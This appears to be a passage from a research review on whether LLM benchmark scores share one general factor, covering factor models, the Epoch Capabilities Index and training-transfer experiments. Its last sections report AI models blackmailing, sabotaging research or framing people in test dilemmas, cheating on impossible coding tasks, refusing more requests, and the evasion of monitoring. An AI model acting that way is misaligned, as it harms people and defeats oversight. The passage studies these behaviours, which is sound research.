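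A similar factor appears in creative tasks. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found in *AGC-Bench* that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas. However, they averaged 67 datasets into six area scores before looking for factors, which hides any differences within an area. AI judges scored 24 of the benchmarks, so preferences shared by the judges could have strengthened the factor, although Beaty and colleagues corrected for how strict each judge was.

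Part of the overlap arises because newer models do better on nearly everything. Krakauer's first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. To remove the trend over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only the deviations, which reduced the share to 77%. The average correlation between the deviations was 0.71, so in a one-factor model the general share would be about 71%, close to Ilić and Gignac's figure.

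The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper is less convincing. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer cautions that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Four models are also too few to show that the general factor weakened, because with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would typically account for around 60% of the variation.

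### What remains after the general factor

To look for group skills, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks' scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden by the general factor.

Most of that negative average correlation comes from subtracting the component. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in it, so a model's five residuals must add up to about zero. If one is above zero, the others must average below zero. For k tests with equal residual variance, this makes the average correlation −1/(k − 1), or −0.25 for five tests.

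The two hardest benchmarks, which test competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still correlated at 0.59. The tests of school mathematics and writing short programs correlated at 0.53. These correlations could reflect group skills, or simply the difference between hard and easy tests.

The most thorough comparison of structures comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*. They used item results for more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The full set has over 20,000 items, too many for these methods, so they repeatedly drew smaller samples and combined the results. Besides the four structures above, they tried six independent skills, one for each benchmark, and a bifactor structure whose group skills can correlate.

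| Structure | Number of factors | RMSEA | AUROC on results left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skills | 6 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 1 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 6 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical | 7 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Bifactor | 7 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated group skills | 7 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure had the lowest RMSEA but predicted new results badly, a typical sign of overfitting. The structure with independent skills had the worst RMSEA but predicted well, probably because a model's results on one benchmark are enough to predict its other results there, even if the structure wrongly assumes that the benchmarks are unrelated.

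Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because it did well on both measures and was easy to interpret. The hierarchical structure did almost as well. The results therefore support the existence of a general skill and narrower ones more clearly than they support any particular arrangement of those skills.

The narrower skills also don't match the benchmarks neatly. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, the flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit isn't enough to show that the six benchmarks measure six skills plus a general one. Every structure, including the preferred one, also left some local dependence and underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The items share something besides the skills in the structure, possibly quirks of format or scoring.

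Some narrower skills depend on how developers train their models. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but the part of IFEval (following instructions) that it didn't explain hardly changed. Models that use a chat format, which usually means a developer has tuned them to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on that part and 1.03 units lower on the part specific to MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These comparisons are between existing models, which can differ in other ways, so they don't prove that tuning harms reasoning.

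Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores, and found a second dimension that depends on the developer. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. This is less than in the other studies, perhaps because these benchmarks were more diverse and included video and computer use.

The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic gave Claude this profile deliberately, by focusing on coding agents.

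Epoch AI also had to estimate each missing score from the five most similar models. If those models often came from the same developer, this could have exaggerated differences between developers. But it can't easily explain why the highest and lowest models divided so cleanly, or why the pattern fits what Anthropic is known to prioritise.

### A general factor without a general skill

A general factor can appear even if no general skill exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection in 1916, and Krakauer lists it among the main challenges to the idea of general intelligence.

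Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and being good at one makes a model no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on its own random 600 skills, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 600. Any two tests will have about 360 skills in common, since about 60% of the skills in one will also be in the other.

If each skill has a variance of 1, the variance of each score is 600 and the covariance between the two scores is 360. The correlation is therefore

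r = 360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6.

Every pair of tests would correlate at about this level, usually between 0.58 and 0.63. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for 64% of the variation. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.77 would fit almost perfectly, even though the scores come from 1,000 unrelated skills.

The tests can draw on different numbers of skills. If one test uses a share p of the skills and another uses a share q, they have pq of the skills in common, and their correlation is pq/√(pq) = √p × √q. A one-factor model also predicts that the correlation is the product of two loadings, so a fit index can't distinguish Thomson's model from one with a real general skill.

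Tests would have to draw on about 73% of all skills to produce the average correlation that Ilić and Gignac found. Such a large share may be plausible, because almost every test requires a language model to understand English, follow instructions and give an answer in the expected form. If two programming tests had more skills in common than they would by chance, they would also produce a group factor.

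The general factor is still useful despite Thomson's argument, because an average score predicts how a model will do on similar tests, whatever produces the correlations. But the argument undermines the inference from one factor to one skill. Only experiments that change a model's training can show whether the factor has a single cause.

### One scale for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts a general factor to practical use. Developers keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy, so an old model and a new one may have no tests in common. ECI places them on one scale by using a version of item response theory in which whole benchmarks take the place of items. The expected score is

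score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. Epoch AI estimates all these values together.

Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a steepness of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on X. A newer one scores 88% on X and 50% on Y, and the newest scores 88% on Y. A rise from 50% to 88% on such a curve is 20 points, so the newest model is 40 points above the old one, although no benchmark was run on both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a value.

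Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain on its capabilities index (ECI) should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. ECI's equal spacing comes from assuming that scores on every benchmark follow curves from the same S-shaped family. If we stretched the top of the scale and bent the curves to match, the index would predict exactly the same scores.

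Claims about the speed of progress depend on this assumption. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. The length of software tasks that models can complete, a different scale, also began to grow faster that year, but by 40% rather than 90%. An acceleration is more believable because it appears on both scales, but its exact size is still uncertain.

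A single scale also can't represent opposite profiles. Most people easily solve the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the reverse. In 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added human test-takers. Each benchmark has a separate loading on each ability, so a model can be ahead of people on one ability and behind on another. The four abilities seemed to represent abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did.

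The count of four axes is less certain. Only 6% of the table of scores was filled in, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different axes. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The fourth axis may also reflect when tests were popular more than it reflects a skill, because nobody had run its most typical benchmarks on models newer than mid-2024.

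Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Readers can therefore see where a model is unusual without trusting automatically discovered axes. But Epoch AI chose the three subjects, so the indices are not evidence that models differ mainly in these subjects.

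### When a limit depends on one number

The difference between one number and several matters most when companies use a measure to decide how fast to develop AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

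In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company. He tracks both loss and a capability index, and argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

The two measures can give considerably different results. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, which normally indicates a stronger model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Burnell and colleagues had similarly found that much older models' skill at predicting text was only weakly related to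 their reasoning.

Kaplan uses a single index for overall capability. As oaoage describes the proposal, Anthropic would also measure how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The size of the general factor indicates how much a limit on the index alone would miss. Suppose the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in scores on a dangerous skill, the average share in the study of 156 models. The remaining 25% has a standard deviation half that of the scores (√0.25 = 0.5). If it is normally distributed, about one model in six will be more than half a standard deviation better at the skill than its general level predicts, and about one in 44 will be more than a full standard deviation better. A developer that trained a model for that skill could create a much larger gap, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores even if they are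 very capable in their field.

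## How the choice of models changes the count

Clustering, effective dimensionality (ED) and factor models all start from correlations across a set of models, so their results depend on which models are included as well as on the tests. Wang's suite of 12 benchmarks has an ED of 2.1 across 295 models, but 4.8 across the stronger half of them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Wang split the 295 models into random halves 500 times, the two halves' EDs differed by only 0.12 on average.

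### Models of different sizes and ages

Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among models of the same generation. A new generation then scores four standard deviations higher on both because its models are larger and have better training data. If we pool equal numbers of old and new models, each test has a variance of 1 within generations and 4 between them, and the tests share all of the variance between generations. Their correlation is therefore 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, and their ED falls from 2 to 1.2, even though the tests are still uncorrelated within each generation.

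Epoch AI gives FrontierMath and a measure of the length of software tasks models can complete as examples of this effect. Both correlate highly with some other benchmarks, even though current models differ on these two.

Differences in model size have a similar effect. Across the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between MATH and MuSR is about 0.5. It fell to 0.32 when Sha and Zhao controlled for size, using the 3,502 models whose size they could determine.

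Including agents from a wide range of dates can also add a dimension. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component separates pre-2025 agents from later ones with an AUROC of 0.97. Sha and Zhao attribute this to a change in how agents navigate a software project. If all the agents came from one year, this component might disappear.

However, age doesn't explain all the overlap between capability tests. Desai and colleagues split their 53 models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. In both groups, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly with each other than those with different labels (the differences were −0.01 and 0.00).

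### Copies and close relatives

Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of open models, which people have fine-tuned, merged with other models, or quantized (stored with less precise parameters to save memory). An analyst who counts every version as a separate case will overestimate the precision of the results, a problem Hardy and colleagues call *pseudo-replication*. The model families that people copy most also influence the results most.

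The four invented models from the start of the report show how large this influence can be. Python and translation scores correlate at −0.22 across models A to D. The correlation rises to +0.10 if people upload nine near-copies of model C, and falls to −0.51 if they copy model D instead.

Hardy and colleagues gave each contributor to the leaderboard an adjustable offset on every ability in their factor model, so that models from one contributor no longer counted as independent evidence. They estimated that the contributor accounted for 8.6% of the variation in benchmark scores, compared with 4.2% for the model's architecture and 1.9% for the type of tuning or deployment.

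Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, the largest share, but they don't affect how models rank on any one benchmark. Differences between contributors accounted for 15% of the remaining variation. These differences move all of a contributor's scores up or down together, so they make the benchmarks overlap more. Another 3.7% of the total variation came from contributors whose models did unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks look more distinct.

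Hardy and colleagues warn against interpreting "contributor" as the effect of a person. The category also reflects training data, computing power and whether a model came with documentation. It doesn't reliably show which models are related either, since two contributors can fine-tune the same base model.

A simpler remedy is to remove closely related models first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes choosing 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This removes copies with unfamiliar names, but it can also exclude independently trained models that happen to succeed on the same items.

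Wang instead took the 148 models in the stronger half of those tested on the 12-benchmark suite, grouped them into 96 families by the start of their names, and kept the best model in each family. This lowered ED from 4.8 to 4.3, so near-copies explain little of the difference in ED between the stronger half and the full set of models.

### How selecting strong models raises the count

Much of that difference comes from the selection itself. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.80 and their scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The sum of a model's two scores then has a variance of 2(1 + 0.8) = 3.6, and the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. We can recover the correlation from these two numbers:

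r = (3.6 − 0.4) / (3.6 + 0.4) = 0.80.

Now keep the half of the models with the highest average score. The variance of the sum falls to 36% of its old value, or 1.31, because the weak models are gone. The difference is independent of the sum, so its variance is still 0.4. The new correlation is

r = (1.31 − 0.4) / (1.31 + 0.4) = 0.53.

If we keep only the top tenth, the variance of the sum falls to 0.61, 17% of its old value, and the correlation falls to 0.21. The tests and the models' abilities are the same as before. The correlation falls because a model with a poor score on one test can enter the selected group only if it has a very good score on the other.

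We can extend this calculation to a whole suite by assuming that all its tests correlate equally. The last column of the table shows the ED that selection alone would then produce in the top half of each of Wang's samples.

| Suite | Models | ED, all models | ED, top half | Top half, from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 4,576 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, smaller sample | 458 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
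| Extended suite, 12 benchmarks | 295 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench, 7 tasks | 37 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

Selection is enough to produce nearly all of the rise in the 12-benchmark suite, and a larger rise than the one observed in the other samples. The LiveBench result is especially weak because its top half has only 19 models, and random scores for 19 models on seven tasks would give an ED of about 5.1.

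Wang writes that the smaller dimensions "become visible" among leading models, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that those models have developed more varied skills. Among the top tenth of models on the 12-benchmark suite, selection alone would give an ED of about 8.4, or 6.5 after adjusting for the small sample of about 30 models. The actual ED was 4.9. Real scores aren't exactly normal or equally correlated, but the gap suggests that strong models still share something besides their general level.

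### Conflicting results for leading models

In Wang's collection of 31 benchmarks, ED fell instead, from 7.1 across all 49 models to 5.7 across the top 25. Selecting the top models should have raised ED, so something else must have outweighed that effect. Having fewer models would by itself lower ED to about 6.2. Many scores were also missing, and Wang filled each gap with an average, which can distort both the correlations and the choice of the top 25. Wang calls the estimate "indicative, not definitive".

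Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated ED for 500 neighbouring models at a time. ED was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for fairly strong ones and 2.52 for the strongest. The rise at the top was not due to chance, since in repeated samples of 300 models from each group, ED averaged 1.60 for the fairly strong models and 2.68 for the strongest. They suggest that leading developers train their models in different ways, with some emphasising reasoning and others knowledge or following instructions.

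They attribute the low value in the middle to scores becoming more positively correlated. This is doubtful, because negative correlations lower ED just as much as positive ones. A group of 500 neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking has similar average scores. If the averages were identical, a model that scored above the group's average on some benchmarks would have to score below it on others. The one large component is therefore more likely to be a trade-off, perhaps between following instructions and mathematics.

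Wang's figure for the top tenth of the same leaderboard is 3.9, although that group contains nearly the same models as Sha and Zhao's top 500. The figures probably differ because Wang first puts all the benchmarks on a common scale, while benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more in Sha and Zhao's main figures.

Zhang and colleagues found more overlap among weak image-and-text models than among strong ones. They argue that weak models are still acquiring basic abilities, which improve many scores at once, while harder tasks bring out differences between strong models. Selection could also contribute if the weak group (the bottom 50 models) covered a wider range of overall performance than the strong group (the top 50).

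ED is higher among the weakest models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But this may be due to noise, because models that mostly guess on the hardest questions have partly random scores.

Saturation can also change the count. ED was 28% lower among later SWE-bench Verified agents, which solved more of the tasks, than among earlier ones. The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao looked at only the 70 tasks on which agents' results still varied about as much as before. Tasks that nearly every agent solves no longer distinguish between agents, so the lower count was partly a ceiling effect.

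### Why MATH and MuSR change sign

MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across the full Open LLM Leaderboard but at −0.64 among 188 of its models. All 15 pairs of benchmarks have positive correlations across the full leaderboard, but six have significant negative correlations among the 188. These are the models with public scores for each subtask, and well-known models are overrepresented among them.

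Sha and Zhao's own results count against their view that model size is the main cause of the reversal. When they controlled for size, the correlation in the smaller set hardly changed, at −0.63. It was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In the full leaderboard, the correlation was positive in all seven subgroups they checked, including groups by size.

Selection for high scores could partly explain the correlation of −0.64. By the calculation above, picking the 188 models with the highest combined scores on the two tests would give a correlation of −0.43. The models weren't picked this way, and even this extreme selection wouldn't produce a correlation as strong as −0.64, so there must be another cause.

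Differences in training are a plausible explanation for the result from the 188 models, though nobody has tested it. Hardy and colleagues estimated how each type of training relates to the part of a benchmark score that general ability doesn't explain. For models with only pretraining, this part was 0.70 units higher on MuSR and 0.61 units lower on MATH. A set that mixes these models with tuned ones could therefore show a trade-off between the two benchmarks.

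Sha and Zhao advise anyone choosing among open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect those that score higher on MATH to tend to score lower on MuSR. Because the correlations in the full leaderboard are positive, this advice is only safe for models similar to the 188.

### Choosing models to fit the claim

A claim about progress over several years should be based on models from all of those years. The high correlations between test scores are then part of the finding, since they show that developers improved many scores together. They are not evidence that the tests are interchangeable for choosing between two current models.

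To choose between candidate models, an evaluator should use models similar to them. The evaluator should select these by release date, size or price rather than by their scores on the suite, because selecting on average score will make the tests look more distinct. The low correlations between tests within the top half of models are real for a buyer who has already ruled out the bottom half, but they are misleading as evidence that strong models have more separate skills than weak ones.

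Before dropping a test for future models, an evaluator should identify its overlap with other tests in older models and check whether that overlap holds in newer ones. Wang did something similar by dividing the 12-benchmark data into four consecutive quarters. Seven benchmarks selected using one quarter's models captured 93–97% of the variation in any other quarter. This check is lenient because seven benchmarks are more than half the suite. Seven random benchmarks preserved the later ranking of models about as well as the selected seven (Kendall's τ of 0.89 and 0.88, respectively).

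In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) advise comparing benchmarks on at least ten models with a range of performance levels, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are in them. A wide range of performance makes agreement easier to detect, but it also raises the correlations.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows this advice with 15 models. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. With 15 models, it is 0.27, which is small enough to tell strong agreement from none. With five models, the minimum in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, it is 0.5.

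### Checking whether the count is stable

An analyst can leave out one developer's models at a time and recalculate the count. If a dimension disappears without a particular developer's models, it may reflect that developer's training choices more than a general division between skills. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component is an obvious case to check.

Analysts can also compare models of similar size, or remove the effect of size statistically. When Wang removed it for the top half of the 12-benchmark suite, ED rose only from 4.8 to 5.1. The Open LLM Leaderboard's ED ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 across Sha and Zhao's seven subgroups, and the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. The overlap between those two benchmarks is therefore much better established than the overlap between MATH and MuSR.

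Desai and colleagues studied 53 models from 31 families, so they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families. To do this, an analyst draws families at random, allowing repeats, includes every model from each family drawn, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Resampling individual models would usually make this interval too narrow, because most samples would still contain some member of each large family.

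Even this method covers only the kinds of models in the data, and it needs enough model families to detect an effect. When Desai and colleagues split their models by release date, eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth kept its sign, but its confidence interval included zero, which they attribute to the smaller samples.

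## Training experiments as a test of a shared skill

Scores from existing models show which abilities rose together, but not whether a developer could have raised one of them alone. The answer would distinguish Epoch AI's "deep" world, where there is a single ability, from its "contingent" world, where developers have to improve each ability separately.

Training a model on a single task should have different effects in the two worlds. Suppose a developer trains a model only on mathematics. In the deep world, its mathematics score can rise only if the one shared ability improves, so its scores in law, programming and translation should rise too. In the contingent world, only its mathematics score should rise.

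Epoch AI finds examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early large language models, trained only to predict web text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Today, developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be odd if one ability determined performance on every task. Epoch AI counts this as evidence for the contingent world, but adds that developers might do the same even if training transferred well between tasks.

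### How to test for transfer

An experimenter can train one copy of a model on task A and another copy on ordinary data, then test both on task B. The two copies need the same amount of training, because more training of almost any kind might raise the score on B. A third copy, trained on B itself, shows how much improvement was possible. One way to express the result is a ratio:

transfer from A to B = (gain on B from training on A) / (gain on B from training on B).

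If training on Java raises a Python score by 6 points and training on Python raises it by 12, the ratio of the first gain to the second is 0.5. In the contingent world, such ratios should be near 0. In the deep world, they should be near 1 if both kinds of training are equally effective. If one kind is twice as effective as the other, the ratios for the two languages should be 2 and 0.5, so their product should still be about 1.

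Transfer from A to B can look stronger than it is if some training examples for A resemble items in B, so the experimenter should remove those items from B. Training can also teach a model the answer format the scoring program requires, such as where to put the final number, which raises its score on B without making it better at the task.

### Transfer to and from mathematics

Many recent experiments use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 problems each. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test.

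| Training problems | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems raised the mathematics score 0.94 times as much as training on mathematics problems did. Training on mathematics problems raised the logic score only 0.12 times as much as training on logic problems did. The product of the two ratios is 0.11, far below the 1 that a single ability would give. The results don't fit separate abilities well either, since the first ratio would then be 0. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its first stage of training, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability, while the logic problems required new learning.

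The starting scores suggest that some of these gains came from learning the form of an answer. The copies began at 8–11% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. After training on mathematics, the model got 19.6%, still below chance. On the mathematics test, MATH500, the copies began at 36–42%, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for the same base model.

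Yin and colleagues checked for this problem. They trained one copy of a model on 5,000 mathematics problems, using a program to check the final answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 chat prompts, using a *reward model*, a second AI model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The mathematics copy reached 79.8% on MATH500 and the chat copy 79.2%. Only 1.8% of the original model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting could explain at most 1.8 points of either gain.

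Transfer was again weaker in the other direction, from mathematics to chat. Chat training raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, from 4.3% to 61.2%. Mathematics training raised it only to 29.9%, which is 0.45 times the gain from chat training. Using the reward model on the mathematics problems increased the score only to 34.3%, so most of the difference came from the prompts.

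*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on mathematics helps other subjects less than one might expect. It compared six subjects, with 1,000 training problems in each. Training on table-reading problems added 14.6 points to the model's score for predicting what a program would do, while mathematics problems added 5.0.

They also estimated transfer without a full training run for every pair of subjects. The *gradient* for a task is the direction in parameter space that would increase the model's error (its loss) fastest, so training takes small steps the other way. A step of size η for task A changes the loss on task B by about

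−η⟨g_A, g_B⟩,

where the brackets mean the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on A should help with B. The gradients for mathematics and programming aligned weakly with those for the other subjects, and least of all with each other. But the inner product is the same in either order, so this estimate can't detect one-way transfer like that from logic to mathematics.

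### When the same training gives different results

Transfer also depends on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems and a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. On an instruction-following test, the original model scored 69.2% and the reinforcement-learning copy 70.0%, but two fine-tuned copies fell to 41–42%.

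Huan and colleagues summarise such results with the Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain on a group of other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics. One fine-tuned copy got 741.5% for other kinds of reasoning, so its average relative gain there was more than seven times its gain on mathematics. The cause was a planning test, ACPBench, on which the copy's score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Without ACPBench, the index falls to −25% for this copy and from about 80% to about 15% for the reinforcement-learning copy.

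The low starting score on ACPBench probably had more to do with how Huan and colleagues ran the test than with the model's ability to plan. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same base model and mathematics problems but measured a starting score of 54.3%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 66.1%, a gain of 12 points, compared with the 55 points Huan and colleagues found. The model also got worse at following instructions, falling from 66.2% to 59.6%, so reinforcement learning doesn't reliably protect other abilities.

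Cheng and colleagues then trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same problems, and its planning score fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of using software tools, Gemma's score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%, while Qwen's had fallen from 30.9% to 22.7%. Whether mathematics training helps with planning or tool use therefore depends on the model.

The training may change which methods a model tends to use more than it changes what the model can do. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that the number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the trained model solved 33% of problems on a single attempt, up from 16% before training. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 27 of the 30 and the trained model solved 25. If training made a model more likely to search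 through every case, for example, its scores would rise on tests where that method works and fall on tests where it doesn't. Scores on two tests could then rise together because the same method works on both.

In other experiments, much of the apparent transfer came from learning the answer format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model's MATH500 score rose from 13% to 65% after it was trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. The paper attributes the initial 13% largely to the model's failure to follow the answer template, which it learned to do in the first stage of training.

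### Disabling parts of a model

An experimenter can also damage a model and see which scores fall together. This requires only one model, rather than a population of models whose scores can be correlated. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Profiling* for ten abilities, including deduction, spatial reasoning and recall of facts. They had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Human experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

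For each ability, they estimated the importance of every parameter θ as

I(θ) = |∂L/∂θ × θ|,

where L is the loss on that ability's questions. This approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were zero. They then set the most important 1.024% of parameters to zero, but only in the feed-forward layers, which process each piece of text separately. Zeroing parameters throughout the network made the model incoherent. Finally, they ran ten benchmarks on the damaged model and calculated

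impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing).

An impact of 0 means the damage made no difference, and an impact of 1 means the score fell to the level of guessing.

Every benchmark depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels often depended on different ones. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes and only modestly on deduction. MBPP, a programming test, depended on almost all ten abilities.

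The damage may not have been very specific to the targeted skill. When Kim and colleagues disabled "quantitative reasoning" in Llama 3.1 8B, its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell only from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04. Its score on Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. The disabled parameters may have had more to do with answering questions in general, or recall of facts may be more fragile. Zeroing the same number of random parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

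The profiles also varied between models. Kim and colleagues compared three models using a similarity score from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.64. Two models would score 0.6 on a benchmark if each relied equally on five abilities and they shared three of them. Ablation can therefore show that two benchmarks depend on the same parts of one model, but another model may perform the same tasks differently.

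### Good behaviour that spreads

The same question applies to safety tests, since training a model to behave well in one setting may or may not improve its behaviour elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them. The baseline model had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

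The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 points. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

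These results are strong evidence of a shared cause, even though such evaluations correlate only weakly across OpenAI's models. The health experiment makes overlap in subject matter an unlikely explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original training had improved scores on seven, so the rewards mattered, not just the conversations.

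The shared cause is less clear. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only the cases that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the new model could have refused the requests it would otherwise have handled badly. The new model also solved more real software problems (30.5%, up from 23.4%), so the training may have made it more careful or capable in general as well as better behaved.

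Anthropic found a case where improvement on one safety test did not carry over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well lowered this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to 3%, and to 1% with about three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

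A different dataset, made up of ordinary chats in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, improved results on both the dilemma test and the audits. Its 3 million tokens (pieces of text) improved the dilemma test result as much as the 85 million tokens in the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on it also had the best overall result for misbehaviour in the audits.

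The two companies' findings are compatible, since in both cases training on material quite unlike the tests improved behaviour broadly. If two tests are distinct in cause whenever a developer can raise the score on one without raising the other, a single selective gain is enough to show that they are distinct, and training on test-like dilemmas produced one. A gain on both tests shows only that one kind of training affects both, and another kind might still raise only one score. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like a test makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

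### Bad behaviour that spreads

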